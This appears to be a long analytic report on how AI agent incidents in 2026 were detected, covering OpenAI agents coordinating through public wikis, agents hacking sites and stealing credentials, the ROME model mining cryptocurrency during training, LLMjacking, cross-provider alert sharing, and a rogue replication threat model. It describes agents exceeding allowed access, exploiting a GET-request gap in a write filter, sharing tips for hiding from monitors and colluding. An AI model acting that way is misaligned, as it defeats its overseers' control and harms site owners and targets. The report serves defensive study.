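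The government was slow too. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and after reading the email it took four days to inform the signals directorate and another week to contact OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found further evidence of government delays in officials' emails and texts. An unexpected message to a public inbox is easy to mistake for spam or a routine bug report, so a developer that needs a quick response should probably contact a national cyber security agency directly.

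### The US guidance of October 2026

On 16 October, three US agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies are NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects national security systems; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cyber security. "Super intelligence" is the US government's preferred term for advanced AI.

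The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the operator's ability to oversee them. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The definition therefore excludes an agent hijacked by a malicious prompt and a criminal's agent that does what the criminal wants. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

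A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking or harm anyone outside the company. Filing real visa applications would probably count, even though the agent didn't break into anything. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI's team saw in May would probably count too, and the message board was at least a near-miss. Under the guidance, developers should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses in advance. At OpenAI, this could have led one team to report what it saw as an incident, so that other teams knew about it.

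Two of the ten practices concern detection. Developers should monitor for unexpected activity, and should test their monitors and protect them from interference. The theft of sensor credentials on 19 July shows why the second practice is necessary. The agencies also want developers to restrict communication between agents to intended channels, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, and identify any route by which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved.

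CyberScoop reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI to monitor other AI systems. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this work because there is too much data for people to read. OpenAI's expanded monitoring also relies on AI for this reason, although people decide how to respond to the most serious alerts. A realistic reading of the advice is that developers should add independent signals, such as network alerts and decoys, rather than have people read every transcript.

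On 27 June, OpenAI's response to its alerts depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. A written policy would reduce this dependence by specifying the response to defined scenarios and enforcing some responses automatically. Developers should also verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July after fixing the flaws it knew about, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

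On reporting, the agencies ask developers to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also recommend a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, which might have helped Hugging Face if it had suspected OpenAI. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of the cause. These records would make later searches more reliable. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing as areas for further work.

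Faster notification would have shortened the Medicare delay by at most about a third, because the rest of it passed before OpenAI found the breach. Detection took up an even larger share of the delay in the police case, where Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip and then notified the department within weeks at most. Better detection would therefore have saved more time in both cases than a strict reporting deadline.

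Fear of legal consequences may also slow reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed and when the company knew helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps someone trying to prevent the next incident. Axios noted that in the week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face break-in. The White House's AI task force has since told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, but a company facing such investigations still has a reason to let its lawyers finish reviewing an incident before it tells anyone.

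## Agents on a German wiki and the search for others

OpenAI's agents also left public traces. Between May and July 2026, agents posted about 18,000 messages on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, and on related sites. Many identified themselves as OpenAI's agents when they signed. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported this on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The four had no access to OpenAI's transcripts and worked from the wiki's public records.

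Anyone can edit DSEWiki, so the agents didn't have to break in to post. But they carried on after a moderator deleted their pages, so from then on at least, they were acting without the site's permission.

### How a wiki became a message board

The agents had to look up statistics on the web within a time limit. According to collusion.wiki, a task usually had five rounds. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of about 43 minutes. From the second question on, the time allowed was very short. An agent had a large advantage if it could copy the answer from another agent that had already seen the same question.

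OpenAI meant the agents to read the web but not write to it. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* how they wrote to it anyway. Browsers normally fetch pages with GET requests and submit changes with POST requests. OpenAI's filter apparently allowed GET almost everywhere and blocked most POST requests, but some very old wiki software accepts edits through either. A message to another agent would therefore have passed the filter as an ordinary page visit, although a monitor that read the full web address would have found the message.

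The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first succeeded on DSEWiki on 24 May. For about three weeks they mainly posted lists of links useful for their tasks. On 16 June activity jumped, and they began addressing each other directly, asking for answers and pooling results. They made about 13,000 edits in the following week. They also used these public pages to exchange tips for getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding from human monitors.

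Reports of the case give different totals. Seetharaman and Satter's Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, published the same day, gives more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki alone. The 18,000 figure includes other wikis, which probably accounts for the difference. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* assigns all 18,000 posts to DSEWiki, although the researchers reported only that most of the activity happened there.

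### Who noticed, and when

At least three groups of people came across the agents' posts, months apart.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | A DSEWiki moderator | Deleted the posts as spam |
| 21 June | Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI | Opened the wiki; the agents' edits stopped the next day |
| Late August | Von Arx and colleagues | Recognised the posts as agents' messages and published a report |

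The moderator saw the posts first but had the least information about them. On 2 June the wiki held mostly lists of links, which look like ordinary wiki spam. By the time the agents were plainly talking to each other, the moderator was already deleting pages in bulk. On 19 June an agent worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name starting with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer.

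The agents made edits on 26 of the 30 days before they stopped on 22 June, and they returned only on 1 and 2 July. DSEWiki publishes its visitors' network addresses, which show visits from 33 addresses linked to OpenAI on 26 June. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the message board and shut the agents down.

That inference is reasonable, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the company's public statement gave no date. If some staff knew in June, it may have been only one team, as it was with the message board on OpenAI's own package server.

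OpenAI was slow to tell the people affected. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts DSEWiki and five other wikis that the agents used. Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September that Leitner had only just received an unsigned email from OpenAI, a few hours after Reuters presented its findings to the company. The email arrived about eleven weeks after the agents' first visits.

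### Why thousands of edits raised no alarm

DSEWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. In the week from 16 June it received about 650 times as many, an average of more than one a minute. A surge this large is very easy to detect statistically. A rule that emailed the operator whenever the site had ten edits in a day could have raised at most two false alarms in the previous decade.

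Such a rule would have added little, though, because the moderator had already noticed the posts and acted on them. The moderator did not recognize them as the work of AI agents, and a volunteer cleaning up an almost abandoned wiki had little reason to look further. Spam is by far the most common explanation for a burst of strange posts, and deleting spam is the right response. Even a moderator who suspected AI agents would have had no obvious place to report them.

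Comparing sites would have helped, because the same odd user names and questions about obscure statistics on several wikis would have been hard to explain as spam. Leitner hosted six of the affected sites, but a host has no routine reason to read what people write on them.

A busier organisation may respond sooner. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* covers a May attack on RubyGems, the public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Researchers later listed a RubyGems hack, dated 5 May to 18 June, among the incidents involving agents. If this was the same attack, RubyGems closed its sign-up page long before outsiders publicly linked agents to the attack, and it could do so without knowing whether the attacker was an agent.

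### How the researchers found it

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Von Arx and colleagues went looking for other agents on the internet. They guessed that if a company lets its agents read the web but blocks them from writing to it, the agents might look for sites where a read request can leave a message. As Willison recounts, the researchers asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model with published weights, to list kinds of software with this weakness, and the list included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. They then used a script to explore each category and asked Kimi for the best-known examples. UseModWiki, the software behind DSEWiki, was the second wiki in its answer.

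This approach needed no sample of the agents' writing, but it depended on the agents having that particular restriction. Agents with unlimited internet access could have used any messaging service and would have had no reason to visit a 25-year-old wiki.

### Whose agents they were

Von Arx and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. Before OpenAI responded, none of it was conclusive.

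The agents used about 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can invent a name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, people could post as agents, so a post signed by an agent didn't prove that an agent had written it, or whose agent it was.

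Real agents also give false names. Some did so in the honeypot experiments, and some on DSEWiki impersonated the site's moderators. The OpenAI names are slightly better evidence than names on Moltbook because the agents were writing for each other and not for an audience, but a prankster with a script could have produced all of them.

The risk of reading too much into a name is clearest when the name is the only evidence. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists a malicious Ruby package called "oaifetchgemugkejy". The first three letters might stand for OpenAI, but the entry doesn't link the package to any company.

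**Network addresses.** According to Seetharaman and Satter, public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other customers use Azure too, so the addresses don't identify the organisation behind the edits, though they make a hobbyist at home less likely. The agents also used the anonymising network Tor and rented machines from Amazon and DigitalOcean, so a search limited to one cloud company's addresses would have missed some of them.

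The visitors' tasks were timed rounds of questions on topics such as the number of cashiers with master's degrees. Such tasks make little sense as a hobby or a business, but they look like the exercises that AI companies use to train and test models. This was good evidence that the visitors were agents under evaluation, and it ruled out most spammers. It was not enough to tell whether the agents were being run by OpenAI, one of its competitors, or a university doing its own test.

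The best public evidence was probably the agents' abrupt stop after the first visits from OpenAI, because it involved one particular company. If the agents' run had ended on a random day that month, the chance of its ending on the day of the first visit or the day after would have been about one in fifteen. The repeated visits afterwards make coincidence even less likely. But the logs would have looked much the same if the agents had belonged to a customer using OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had looked at the wiki and then cut the customer off.

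The evidence TechSpot lists includes requests by ChatGPT to fetch the wiki's pages. These requests are weak evidence, since any ChatGPT user can ask it to open a web page.

TechSpot wrote at the time that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution. OpenAI then acknowledged the wiki incident in a statement after the Reuters story. It called the incident a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions. The European Commission also said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. OpenAI's acknowledgement outweighs all the other evidence, because a company has little reason to claim a scandal that isn't its own.

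Both the researchers and OpenAI regard the wiki agents as separate from those that attacked Hugging Face. The wiki agents had permission to use the web and were doing ordinary research, not a hacking test.

### The volunteer search

The report included the agents' posts as a download, and within hours other people were using them to look for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the posts to an AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that shares its finds on Discord.

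For the second Reuters story, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Most of them looked for one or more of these:

- strings of data from DSEWiki that also appeared on another site at about the same time
- identical or similar user names
- answers to the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa
- edits from Azure addresses

An identical long string is the strongest of these matches, since two unrelated visitors are unlikely to both produce it. A shared topic is much weaker, because students and journalists also look up cancer statistics. After 4 September, anyone could copy the agents' names and phrases onto another site as a joke, so a match is much more convincing if the site's own records date it to before the report.

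The investigators counted different things:

| Who counted | Sites | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kenneth DeGraff, software developer | At least 10 | Sites holding information that agents had left |
| Von Arx and colleagues, updated report | 10 | Previously undisclosed sites |
| Swarmchasers | At least 14 | Likely agent activity, mostly a handful of posts per site |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | 18 | Previously undisclosed sites used between May and July |
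| Von Arx's group, running tally | 23 | Finds that it considered credible |

The lists overlap, so adding them up would count many sites more than once. Most of them include the same open wikis, text-sharing sites, and link shorteners run by two universities. Reuters could not verify each site, but everyone it spoke to agreed there were more than ten.

Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher had set up in 2008, leaving links to help each other. Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on Iowa cancer statistics. DeGraff found that agents had picked up access keys that people had left exposed online and used them to get public crime figures from an FBI site. Some of the evidence came from a statistics page for Vanderbilt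 University's link shortener. Agents had requested one link tens of thousands of times, which recorded their queries and one person's access key in a log that anyone could read.

Few of these sites could be tied to a company. Axios reported on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki, and that Swarmchasers had not traced most of its finds to anyone. The University of Toronto, whose link shortener was on several lists, said OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity", which is partial confirmation at best. The link between OpenAI and the other sites depends on their resemblance to DSEWiki. Long matching strings are fairly good evidence of the same group of agents, but three posts on a similar topic are little more than a lead.

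### Traces in a web scanner

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of a different sort of public record. Urlquery.net is a security service that opens suspicious web addresses for users and publishes a report on each. An agent with restricted access can use the service to fetch pages it can't reach directly. The researchers, several of them at the AI research organisation Transluce, released tens of thousands of requests that appear to have come from agents.

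The clearest activity began on 6 March, about two months before the first edits on the wikis. An agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried to get the data directly, then through a service that turns web pages into text, and finally by packing a small program into a web address. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique. They went to many of the same data sources as the wiki agents' requests, and their number fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. The latest similar requests date from 16 September. The researchers also found simpler requests from November 2025, but are less sure that these came from the same agents.

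The records also revealed three hacking attempts that the wiki posts had not. Each time, agents failed to get data in the normal way and then tried to hack the site that held it. The targets were a University of New Mexico library, the statistics service Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues found no sign that any attempt succeeded. They link the last two to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing. There is some outside support for the Australian case. On the day of publication, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had got into several Australian government websites, and the researchers think the incidents probably overlap.

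Site owners can search records that volunteers never see. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published an investigation of its own sites on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. Volunteers might have found the edits, but they probably could not have found the failed attacks or measured the traffic. Even with these records, the foundation said only that it believed the agents were OpenAI's.

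The outage happened in May, and the foundation went looking for agents only after other cases had become public.

### What these searches miss

Von Arx told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there". Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they haven't seen, and in principle it could help here. If one search finds *n*₁ sites, another finds *n*₂, and *m* sites are on both lists, the estimated total is

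*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose Yoon's 18 sites and Von Arx's 23 had 12 in common (an invented figure). The estimate would be 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35 sites, of which the two lists together would contain 29. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. Neither is true, since most investigators began with the same posts from DSEWiki and searched for the same phrases. They would tend to find the same sites, which makes the overlap *m* too large and the estimate too low.

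Searching for phrases used by one group of agents also mostly finds more agents from that group. Another company's agents, with different tasks and habits, could have used dozens of wikis without matching anything on the volunteers' lists. Cable and colleagues found the longer history on urlquery.net by looking at that service, which the wiki search had not covered.

Some evidence is gone because DSEWiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, and another affected wiki only of edits longer than 100. Shorter messages disappeared when a moderator deleted the page. Other channels were never public. Cable and colleagues could not see private scans on Urlquery.net, and agents that exchanged messages through a private chat group, a password-protected document or an email account would leave nothing for a search engine to index.

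Agents that leave no readable text are even harder to find. An agent working alone has no need to write notes, and encrypted notes would contain no names or questions to match. An agent that only reads web pages may leave no trace except a line in each site's server log, and few sites publish those logs as DSEWiki does. On most websites, outsiders could not have seen the addresses that pointed to Azure or the visits from OpenAI in June.

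## What cloud and model providers can see

An agent that never posts on a public website still needs a computer to run its model, and whoever supplies that computer may have records that outsiders can't search. How much the supplier can read depends on how the agent gets its model.

| Where the model comes from | Who can read the prompts | Who pays | Main evidence for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
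| An account with a model provider | The provider | The account holder | Content and pace of requests |
| Someone else's account or model server | The provider or the server's owner, if they keep logs | The victim | Prompts, unexpected bills or load |
| Weights on rented machines | Usually only the renter | The renter | Network traffic, load on the chips |
| Weights on hijacked machines | The machines' owner, if they look | The machines' owner | Bills, load, traffic |

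### How Anthropic detected GTG-1002

GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, used ordinary accounts. Anthropic detected the group's operation in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or choosing which data to take. Claude Code did most of the work in between. In one example, it spent one to four hours scanning a target and preparing an attack, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result.

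A filter that judged one request at a time had little to go on. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing authorized tests, and their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. The pattern across many requests was harder to explain away:

- At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second.
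- The agents took in far more data than they wrote, because they were analysing stolen files and not explaining anything to a reader.
- Claude kept track of each operation over several days, so the work could resume where it had stopped.

Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, but doesn't say which measurement led to the detection. It presents the first two patterns as evidence that the AI was working by itself, and they are part of the basis for its estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. They are weaker evidence of an attack, since a coding agent reading a large codebase also sends rapid requests and writes much less than it reads.

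After the first detection, Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign, banning accounts as it identified them. That is long compared with the two to six hours the agents needed to search a database and extract its contents. The report doesn't give a start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't calculate its dwell time. It also doesn't name the victims or explain how Anthropic connected the group to China.

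A provider can learn more by comparing cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of Anthropic's misuse investigations by the attackers' techniques. It challenges the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication shows how dangerous the attacker is. That challenge makes sense if a model can supply the skill. In September 2026 Anthropic published another misuse report, which the malware catalogue Malpedia links to 37 labelled groups. Anthropic can see only what attackers do with Claude.

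### One attacker, several providers

A spring 2026 campaign shows how unevenly the evidence can be spread. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who ran DeepSeek's model in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The hacker used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of running the model's publicly available weights elsewhere, so DeepSeek's servers received every step of the agent's reasoning.

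Unit 42 found the campaign because the agent made a mistake. In response to a command the attacker sent through Telegram, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the attacker's settings, access keys, target lists and session logs on the open internet. Pasquini and colleagues point out that a defender without those files would have had to infer the model and harness from what reached the targets.

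Unit 42 recovered one autonomous session, dated 7 May, and found no human input after the initial task. The agent tried to attack servers running one program, concluded that few were exploitable, and switched to n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It found about 25,000 n8n installations in China, sampled about 100, and probed roughly 40. It found three running vulnerable versions but couldn't break into any of them. The confirmed damage came from the hacker's manual attacks, which took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers.

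At least four model providers had some contact with the attacker:

| Provider | What the attacker did there | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Ran the autonomous attacks | Unit 42 describes none |
| OpenAI | Probably some work on attack code; no chat logs survived on the exposed server | Refused some requests, then disabled an account it believes is linked |
| Anthropic | Connection tests and one request to install a package | None described |
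| Alibaba Cloud | Two sessions with the coding tool Qwen Code | None described |

OpenAI disabled the attacker's account before Unit 42 shared its findings, so OpenAI's monitoring worked without outside help. Disabling the account did not stop the attacker's sessions at DeepSeek. Anthropic saw only a few connection tests, which were hardly enough to recognise an attack. The attacker also reached OpenAI and Anthropic through a third-party proxy, which makes an account harder to link to a person.

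IT Brew dates Unit 42's report to 30 July, twelve weeks after the recovered session, but neither source gives the date of discovery. The case provides little evidence of how often such campaigns are discovered, because this discovery depended on an error that most operators would try to avoid.

### An agent built to use stolen models

In LLMjacking, attackers avoid needing their own account by using a stolen access key or a model server that its owner has left open to the internet. The victim pays for the computing and loses the account if the provider bans it.

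In October 2026 the security company Symantec described an agent designed to work this way. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, explains that Symantec ran a honeypot that imitated an unprotected AI service. During the summer, the agent's operators sent it their complete working prompt, expecting a live model to carry out the instructions. This observation is more limited than the headlines, which described an agent that hijacks AI models.

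The prompt contained instructions for the model to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It came with about 74 tool definitions, including tools for scanning the internet and controlling a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). A day later, the model received a request from a different address to decode a script that downloaded XMRig, a common program for mining the cryptocurrency Monero.

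The honeypot ran neither the tools nor the script, so Symantec captured a plan for an autonomous attack, not a record of one. The 100,000 steps are a limit in the instructions. People wrote those instructions and set the goal. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that an operator "can hand the model a goal and let it work". It isn't known whether this agent ever worked for long without supervision.

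Other decoys suggest that people are often still involved. Zenity Labs, which studies attacks on AI agents, recorded an attacker using an exposed model server to attack a real target. Repeated commands to try again suggested that a person was directing the attack. On 19 March 2026, a different visitor connected a desktop chat program to a server and sent it the tools of HexStrike AI, which lets a model run more than 150 security programs. On 12 June, Sysdig, a cloud-security company, saw an attacker use an exposed model to drive an automated hacking tool.

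Sysdig cites a count of about 175,000 exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running models locally, that thieves could steal from. Thieves also look for access to paid services. Microsoft (2026) describes an intrusion into RAGFlow, a program for building AI search tools, in which the attacker planted code to intercept any model-provider credentials that users entered.

Most contact with an exposed model is still someone checking whether it works. Symantec's honeypot received more than 127,000 requests, mainly scans, attempts to use stolen keys, and searches for exposed settings files. Techzine reports that another set of honeypots logged 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that sold access to other people's AI systems, though neither total is a count of agents.

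### What the victim of stolen access can see

When an attacker steals access to a model, the victim receives the attacker's instructions, which most victims of an intrusion never see. If the owner of a model server logs its requests, an agent like the one Symantec found will leave its goal and full list of tools in the log. Searching the log for tools that scan the internet or control a botnet should raise few false alarms on a server that normally summarises invoices. But the owner of an exposed test server may not log requests, and an owner who forgot to set a password probably doesn't read the logs.

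When an attacker uses a stolen key, the provider can read the requests too. It can usually also compare them with the account's normal history, which it couldn't do with GTG-1002 because accounts opened for an attack have no such history. A sudden change in the account's prompts, tools or network address therefore stands out.

Bills can also reveal the theft, but only for paid services. The owner of a private server isn't charged per request, so they would have to notice slower answers or heavier processor use.

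### How clouds look for stolen computing

Cloud providers had to deal with stolen computing power long before AI agents, mostly because of cryptocurrency mining. They and their customers can look for signs of it in bills, processor load, and the addresses a machine contacts.

A billing alarm compares today's cost with the normal cost. Suppose a customer spends an average of $10,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $500, and sets an alarm at three standard deviations above the average, or $11,500. An intruder who rents a machine with eight AI chips at $3 an hour each adds $576 a day, which usually won't trigger the alarm. For a smaller customer who spends $200 a day, with a standard deviation of $20, the same rule sets the alarm at $260, and the same machine would trigger it. The large customer can catch smaller increases by setting a separate alarm for each project, especially for projects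 that have never used AI chips.

If costs follow a normal distribution, each of these alarms goes off by mistake on about 0.135% of days, or once every two years. That is tolerable for a single customer. A cloud company that investigated the same alarm for a million customers would have about 1,350 false alarms to check a day.

The addresses a machine connects to are often better evidence of mining. Most miners work through a pool, a service that hands out pieces of work and divides the earnings, so the machine has to stay in contact with the pool. Darktrace, which sells network monitoring, describes a rented Amazon server that passed requests on to AI models. The server downloaded 3.42 MB from an address that appeared to host the mining program XMRig, and a few minutes later it connected to a mining pool. Darktrace had no logs from the server and couldn't tell how the miner had started,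 but it concluded from those two connections that someone had compromised the server.

No public figures appear to exist for what share of mining cloud providers detect, or how often they mistake other activity for mining. The published cases are all successful detections, so they can't be used to estimate how much mining providers miss.

### The ROME case

In one case the miner was an AI agent in training. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how they developed ROME, a coding model. ROME has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. During reinforcement learning, ROME practised tasks by running commands in a restricted environment.

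*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, outside the training system. The firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first suspected an outside intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's alert times with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant actions.

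The agent had also opened a tunnel to an outside address, which could have let someone there connect back into the server. It had used some of the team's AI chips to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers write that neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

ROME was a stray agent rather than an escaped model, because its weights stayed on servers where its developers meant to run them. It is still the closest documented case to an agent running its own weights on cloud machines. The cloud's firewall records showed that something was wrong, but not that an agent was responsible. The developers had the transcripts but apparently didn't search them for this behaviour until the firewall had detected a problem. Recognising the agent required both the firewall records and the transcripts.

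The paper gives no dates, no amount of currency mined, and no owner for the outside address or the proceeds. It also doesn't reproduce the log entries, so a reader can't tell whether the model deliberately started mining or, for example, installed a package that contained a miner. The researchers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training, which suggests that mining served the agent's task, but they don't explain how. The evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic is much stronger than the evidence about why it took them.

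### Why a language model looks like ordinary business

The firewall could flag ROME partly because mining and tunnels are unusual on a training server. If an unauthorized agent only ran a language model there, the same methods would have much less to detect.

The three kinds of evidence that help reveal a miner are less useful for finding an unauthorized AI model. A miner typically keeps a processor busy all day, which is odd for a web server, but cloud companies expect AI chips to be busy because customers rent them to run models. A company's server also has few innocent reasons to contact a mining pool. A model has no equivalent of a pool. It exchanges text with whatever program is using it, often through the same interface as thousands of commercial products. Software is weak evidence too, because lawful customers and intruders can download the same weights and run them with the same open-source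 programs.

Bills still help detect a hijacked machine, because its owner is charged for work they didn't order. But an operator who rents the machine and pays on time looks like any other customer to the cloud company. Large models need expensive hardware, so the number of machines might attract attention, but start-ups also rent large numbers of AI chips at short notice.

Model traffic is now common enough that malware imitates it. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, analysed a malicious program whose messages to its operator looked like calls to a popular language-model service. Its researchers speculate that the attackers wanted to look legitimate to network administrators. The replies didn't follow the real service's format, so a company that decrypted its traffic could have spotted the difference.

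A cloud company could learn more by inspecting the memory of its customers' machines. But this would expose the private data of customers such as hospitals and banks, and some clouds sell machines designed to prevent such inspection. Complaints from an agent's targets are more practical evidence. If a rented machine scans the internet or tries stolen passwords, the targets can report it to the cloud company, which can identify the customer. Complaints won't reveal an agent that harms nobody outside its own machine.

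### Sharing alerts between providers

In these cases, each company held evidence that would have been more useful to another. OpenAI disabled an account while a related attack ran at DeepSeek. Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alerts, and ROME's developers had the explanation. They could combine the two quickly because the developers were the firewall's customers, but separate companies need an agreed way to share such evidence.

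The first of two proposals from Mittelsteadt and colleagues is an agent security alert standard. Companies that provide agents would report threats in a common format, so that others could read the reports quickly and act on them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want an industry group or a trusted standards body to write the standard.

The second is an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, a global institution that would collect signals from model providers, cloud platforms and others, analyse them together, and coordinate efforts to stop an attack. It is based on the Global Signal Exchange, which pools information about online scams. Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that existing arrangements for sharing threat information are divided by industry and country, but agents could attack many industries and countries at once.

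A simplified example shows what an exchange could add. Suppose two providers each have 1,000 mildly suspicious accounts, and each account has contacted *k* = 30 organisations, as many as GTG-1002 targeted. If unrelated accounts choose at random from *N* = 1,000,000 organisations, two of them will share on average

λ = *k*²/*N* = 0.0009

targets. The chance that they share at least *m* targets is about λᵐ/*m*!. There are a million pairs of accounts to compare, so about 900 pairs will share one target by coincidence, but fewer than one pair will share two. Two accounts with several targets in common therefore probably belong to the same operation, even if neither provider had enough evidence to act alone.

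Many unrelated accounts will contact the same large technology companies because real targets aren't random, so an exchange would have to give those matches less weight. It would also find nothing if the attacker's other provider didn't take part. An exchange that American and European governments helped to set up might struggle to recruit DeepSeek, which is a Chinese company.

### Privacy and cost

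Prompts contain private material, so a provider that forwarded whole conversations from suspicious accounts would reveal the secrets of any innocent customer it had flagged. Security testers would be at particular risk, because their legitimate requests look just like the ones GTG-1002 disguised as testing. Their conversations could also reveal which organisations they are testing, and those organisations may have weaknesses.

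The providers in the example need to exchange only account labels and targets, not conversations. They could also replace each target's name with a code computed from it, so that the same name always gives the same code. This gives only weak protection, because anyone with a list of organisations can compute their codes and match them to the names. Cryptographic methods can let two parties find only the entries their lists share, but these take more computation and still reveal the matches.

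A false match could do more harm than an ordinary false alarm. If every member of the exchange blocked an account because of one company's report, an innocent customer might lose access to all the leading models at once. Requiring each provider to check its own records before acting would reduce that risk but would delay the response somewhat.

Those checks and the writing of alerts both need staff. A large AI company already has a team for such investigations. A small firm that resells access to models may have nobody, though its records are especially useful when attackers use proxies. If 50 members each sent 20 alerts a day, every member would receive 980 from the others. At five minutes each, reading them would take more than 80 hours a day. The exchange would therefore have to match the alerts centrally and send each member only those that concern it. Someone would have to fund the centre,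 and members would have to trust it with their data.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues ask governments and companies to start by planning the exchange. They also propose a feasibility study of shared sensors similar to CRISP, a US programme that analyses network data from energy companies. The providers could test the idea more cheaply by matching old records from campaigns they have already identified. This would show how much earlier the combined signals would have exposed an attack and how many innocent accounts they would have flagged.

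## The rogue replication threat model and its assumption of hiding

A cloud company would have little reason to investigate a model running on its own weights, on machines that somebody pays for on time. Some accounts of how people could lose control of AI start from this possibility. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, describes how escaped weights could lead to a large population of agents that nobody controls. For this to happen, the agents would have to stay out of the authorities' reach while they multiplied.

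### From escaped weights to a growing population

The scenario has five steps:

1. A model's weights get out, through a leak, a theft or self-exfiltration.
2. Agents running on those weights obtain computing power and money.
3. They use the money to run more copies, so the population grows.
4. The authorities try to shut the population down but can't remove agents as fast as new ones appear.
5. The population becomes large enough to do serious harm.

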